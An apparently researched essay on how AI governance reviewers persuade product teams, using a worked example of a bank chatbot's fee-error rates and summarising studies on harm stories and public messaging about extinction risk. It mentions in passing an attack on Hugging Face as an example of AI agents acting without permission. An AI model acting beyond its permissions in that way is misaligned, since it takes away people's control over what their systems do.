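Governance staff also gained influence during crises, and this could lead to lasting change. An engineer who worked on misinformation told Ahlawat and colleagues that product teams were more cooperative around elections and periods of unrest, when a mistake could become a scandal. A measure the engineer had developed to distinguish kinds of sensitive content in those periods later led to a broader project.

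Relying on crises has drawbacks. People may already have been harmed, and rushed repairs are often poor. One company added a blocklist of forbidden terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the blocklist broke other systems. Interviewees at different companies said that some faults in generative AI products were known internally before release and later made the news. A reviewer who has already documented such a fault and proposed a repair can offer it when executives suddenly want one.

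These accounts show which arguments staff believe worked. Nobody counted how many launches changed after each kind of argument, and people may remember their successes better than their failures.

### One refusal, argued again

Suppose the bank's chatbot answers questions about overdraft fees. A reviewer tells the product team that it "might cause harm to vulnerable customers" and asks for a two-week delay. The team refuses. Their refusal is fairly reasonable, because the reviewer hasn't explained who would be harmed, how often, or what the team should change, and could give the same warning about almost any chatbot.

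The reviewer could also present the same point as a legal duty. American law forbids deceptive practices in consumer finance, so a bank may be liable if its chatbot misstates the bank's fees. If the bank's lawyers agree, the team must either fix the fault or find a senior manager willing to accept the legal risk in writing. The reviewer should ask the lawyers before making this argument, because a team that catches a reviewer exaggerating the law will have good reason to doubt the next warning.

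The reviewer could instead give a failure rate. Suppose the chatbot got the fee wrong in 3 of 300 test questions in fluent English and 8 of 100 in poor English, and the bank expects 10,000 fee questions a month, 500 of them in poor English.

| Customers' English | Questions a month | Error rate | Wrong answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Poor | 500 | 8% | 40 |
| All | 10,000 | 1.35% | 135 |

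The team now knows what to fix and can repeat the test to check whether the fix worked. It can also dispute whether a delay is worthwhile. If each wrong answer costs the bank $30 in refunds and staff time, the fault costs about $4,000 a month, so a two-week delay that costs $20,000 would take about five months to pay for itself. The team might therefore launch on time and send fee questions to human staff until it has fixed the chatbot. That would protect customers as well as a delay would, and the two sides were unlikely to think of it while arguing about whether the chatbot "might cause harm".

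A reviewer can also measure a fall in the failure rate, whereas a prevented harm leaves no evidence and people have to imagine what would have happened without the review. If the repaired chatbot makes no mistakes in 200 new questions in poor English, the reviewer can show that the error rate has fallen from about 8% to probably below 1.5%, the upper limit of a 95% confidence estimate.

### What the successful arguments leave out

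Harms that fit none of these arguments tend to go unaddressed. Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the "minimum viable product", the most basic version a company can release. One product manager said that if there is no legal risk in the near or medium term and fairness work clearly hurts the product's results, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road".

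Suppose, for example, that the chatbot team has time for only one improvement. It could halve the error rate for fluent customers, which would prevent about 48 wrong answers a month, or cut the rate for customers with poor English to 1%, which would prevent 35. A team with a target for total errors would choose the first option. Total errors would fall, but customers with poor English would then be 16 times as likely as fluent customers to get a wrong answer, up from 8 times.

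Small groups lost out in a similar way at the companies in the study. An engineer wanted to promote better local content to help people take part in civic life, but the team that owned the product resisted because the "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets. Other interviewees said legal compliance had taken over their teams' goals, leaving less time for explaining AI decisions and giving users more control.

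A successful argument can lead to a harmful remedy. If a reviewer presents offensive output as a risk to the company, the quickest response may be to block every mention of certain identities. This avoids a scandal but leaves people with those identities out of the product.

The legal argument also risks encouraging decoupling. Deng and colleagues point to the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law. Companies responded to vague legal duties by creating personnel procedures, and courts came to accept these as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed for employees. Governance staff who win a new AI review by citing the law could end up with a review that likewise changes little. Appeals to profit carry a similar risk, since a company that wants a good reputation may settle for publicity.

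Deng and colleagues suggest that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. At the bank, a named manager could then have to record why an 8% error rate for one group of customers is acceptable. The manager might still accept that rate, but could no longer rely on the average alone.

Catastrophic risks such as extinction are hard to fit into any of these arguments at an ordinary company, because they are not faults that a bank, for example, could find in its chatbot. Reviewers at a large frontier developer, however, can use the legal argument by citing the company's duties under SB 53.

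### Severe stories about a team's own product

Legal and product arguments have succeeded, but an experiment published after the review's cut-off date suggests that reviewers need not avoid frightening material. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first spent about 22 hours observing meetings at an organisation with well-developed governance. Its data scientists largely ignored the assessment forms. One skipped the fairness sections, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to satisfy clients.

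The researchers then used a language model to write short stories about harms that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, software that schedules lift repairs keeps postponing maintenance on a building's accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it. The researchers designed these "sticky stories" to be concrete, surprising and severe. Evaluators rated 99% of them severe, compared with 68% of stories produced by a simpler method.

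In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read the sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who read the ordinary ones, and came up with about five times as many new categories of harm. The sticky stories were more alarming, so severity by itself doesn't seem to deter practitioners. In the earlier meetings, they objected instead that the warnings had nothing to do with their work.

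However, the study was small and measured how practitioners thought about harms, not whether they changed a product. An invented story also shows only that a harm is conceivable. If the bank's reviewer tells the team about a customer who loses her rent money because of a wrong fee, the team should still ask how often that would happen. A reviewer who tells vivid stories about very unlikely harms could come to seem alarmist.

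### Replacing extinction with nearer harms

Some safety advocates want to change their public message in a similar way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns should talk less about extinction and more about jobs, children and relationships. They take the risk of extinction seriously, and hope that concern about nearer harms will build support for laws that also reduce catastrophic risks.

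Three psychological reasons have been proposed for why extinction messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These are general findings about people, so on their own they don't show that any particular warning about AI has failed.

The direct evidence is a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, which tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

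This method produces a clear ranking because people can't call every message excellent. But it measures only relative appeal, not how many people each message would persuade. Respondents also didn't have to act on any message by signing or sending something. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected this worry to political action, so the jobs theme may not prompt such action even though it ranked first.

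The study's summary slightly overstates the result by describing existential risk as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics. In the detailed results, it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The test also took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, which gave the public a real example of AI agents acting without permission.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They know how to test messages, but other evidence on how public concern is changing is inconsistent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the foundation's research as showing that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues write that such concern has held steady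 at around 60%. Differences in the questions may explain the gap, but campaigners shouldn't rely on either trend until someone has asked the same question repeatedly.

A longer argument about extinction can change minds, at least among people willing to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it. The survey did not measure whether anyone acted on their beliefs.

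None of this research tested companies, and the message that works best on the public may work poorly on a product team. Job losses ranked first in the message test, but the same subject put managers off AI in Merritt and colleagues' experiment. At the bank, a reviewer who wants the chatbot to quote the right fee would do better to start with the fact that 8 in 100 of its answers are wrong.
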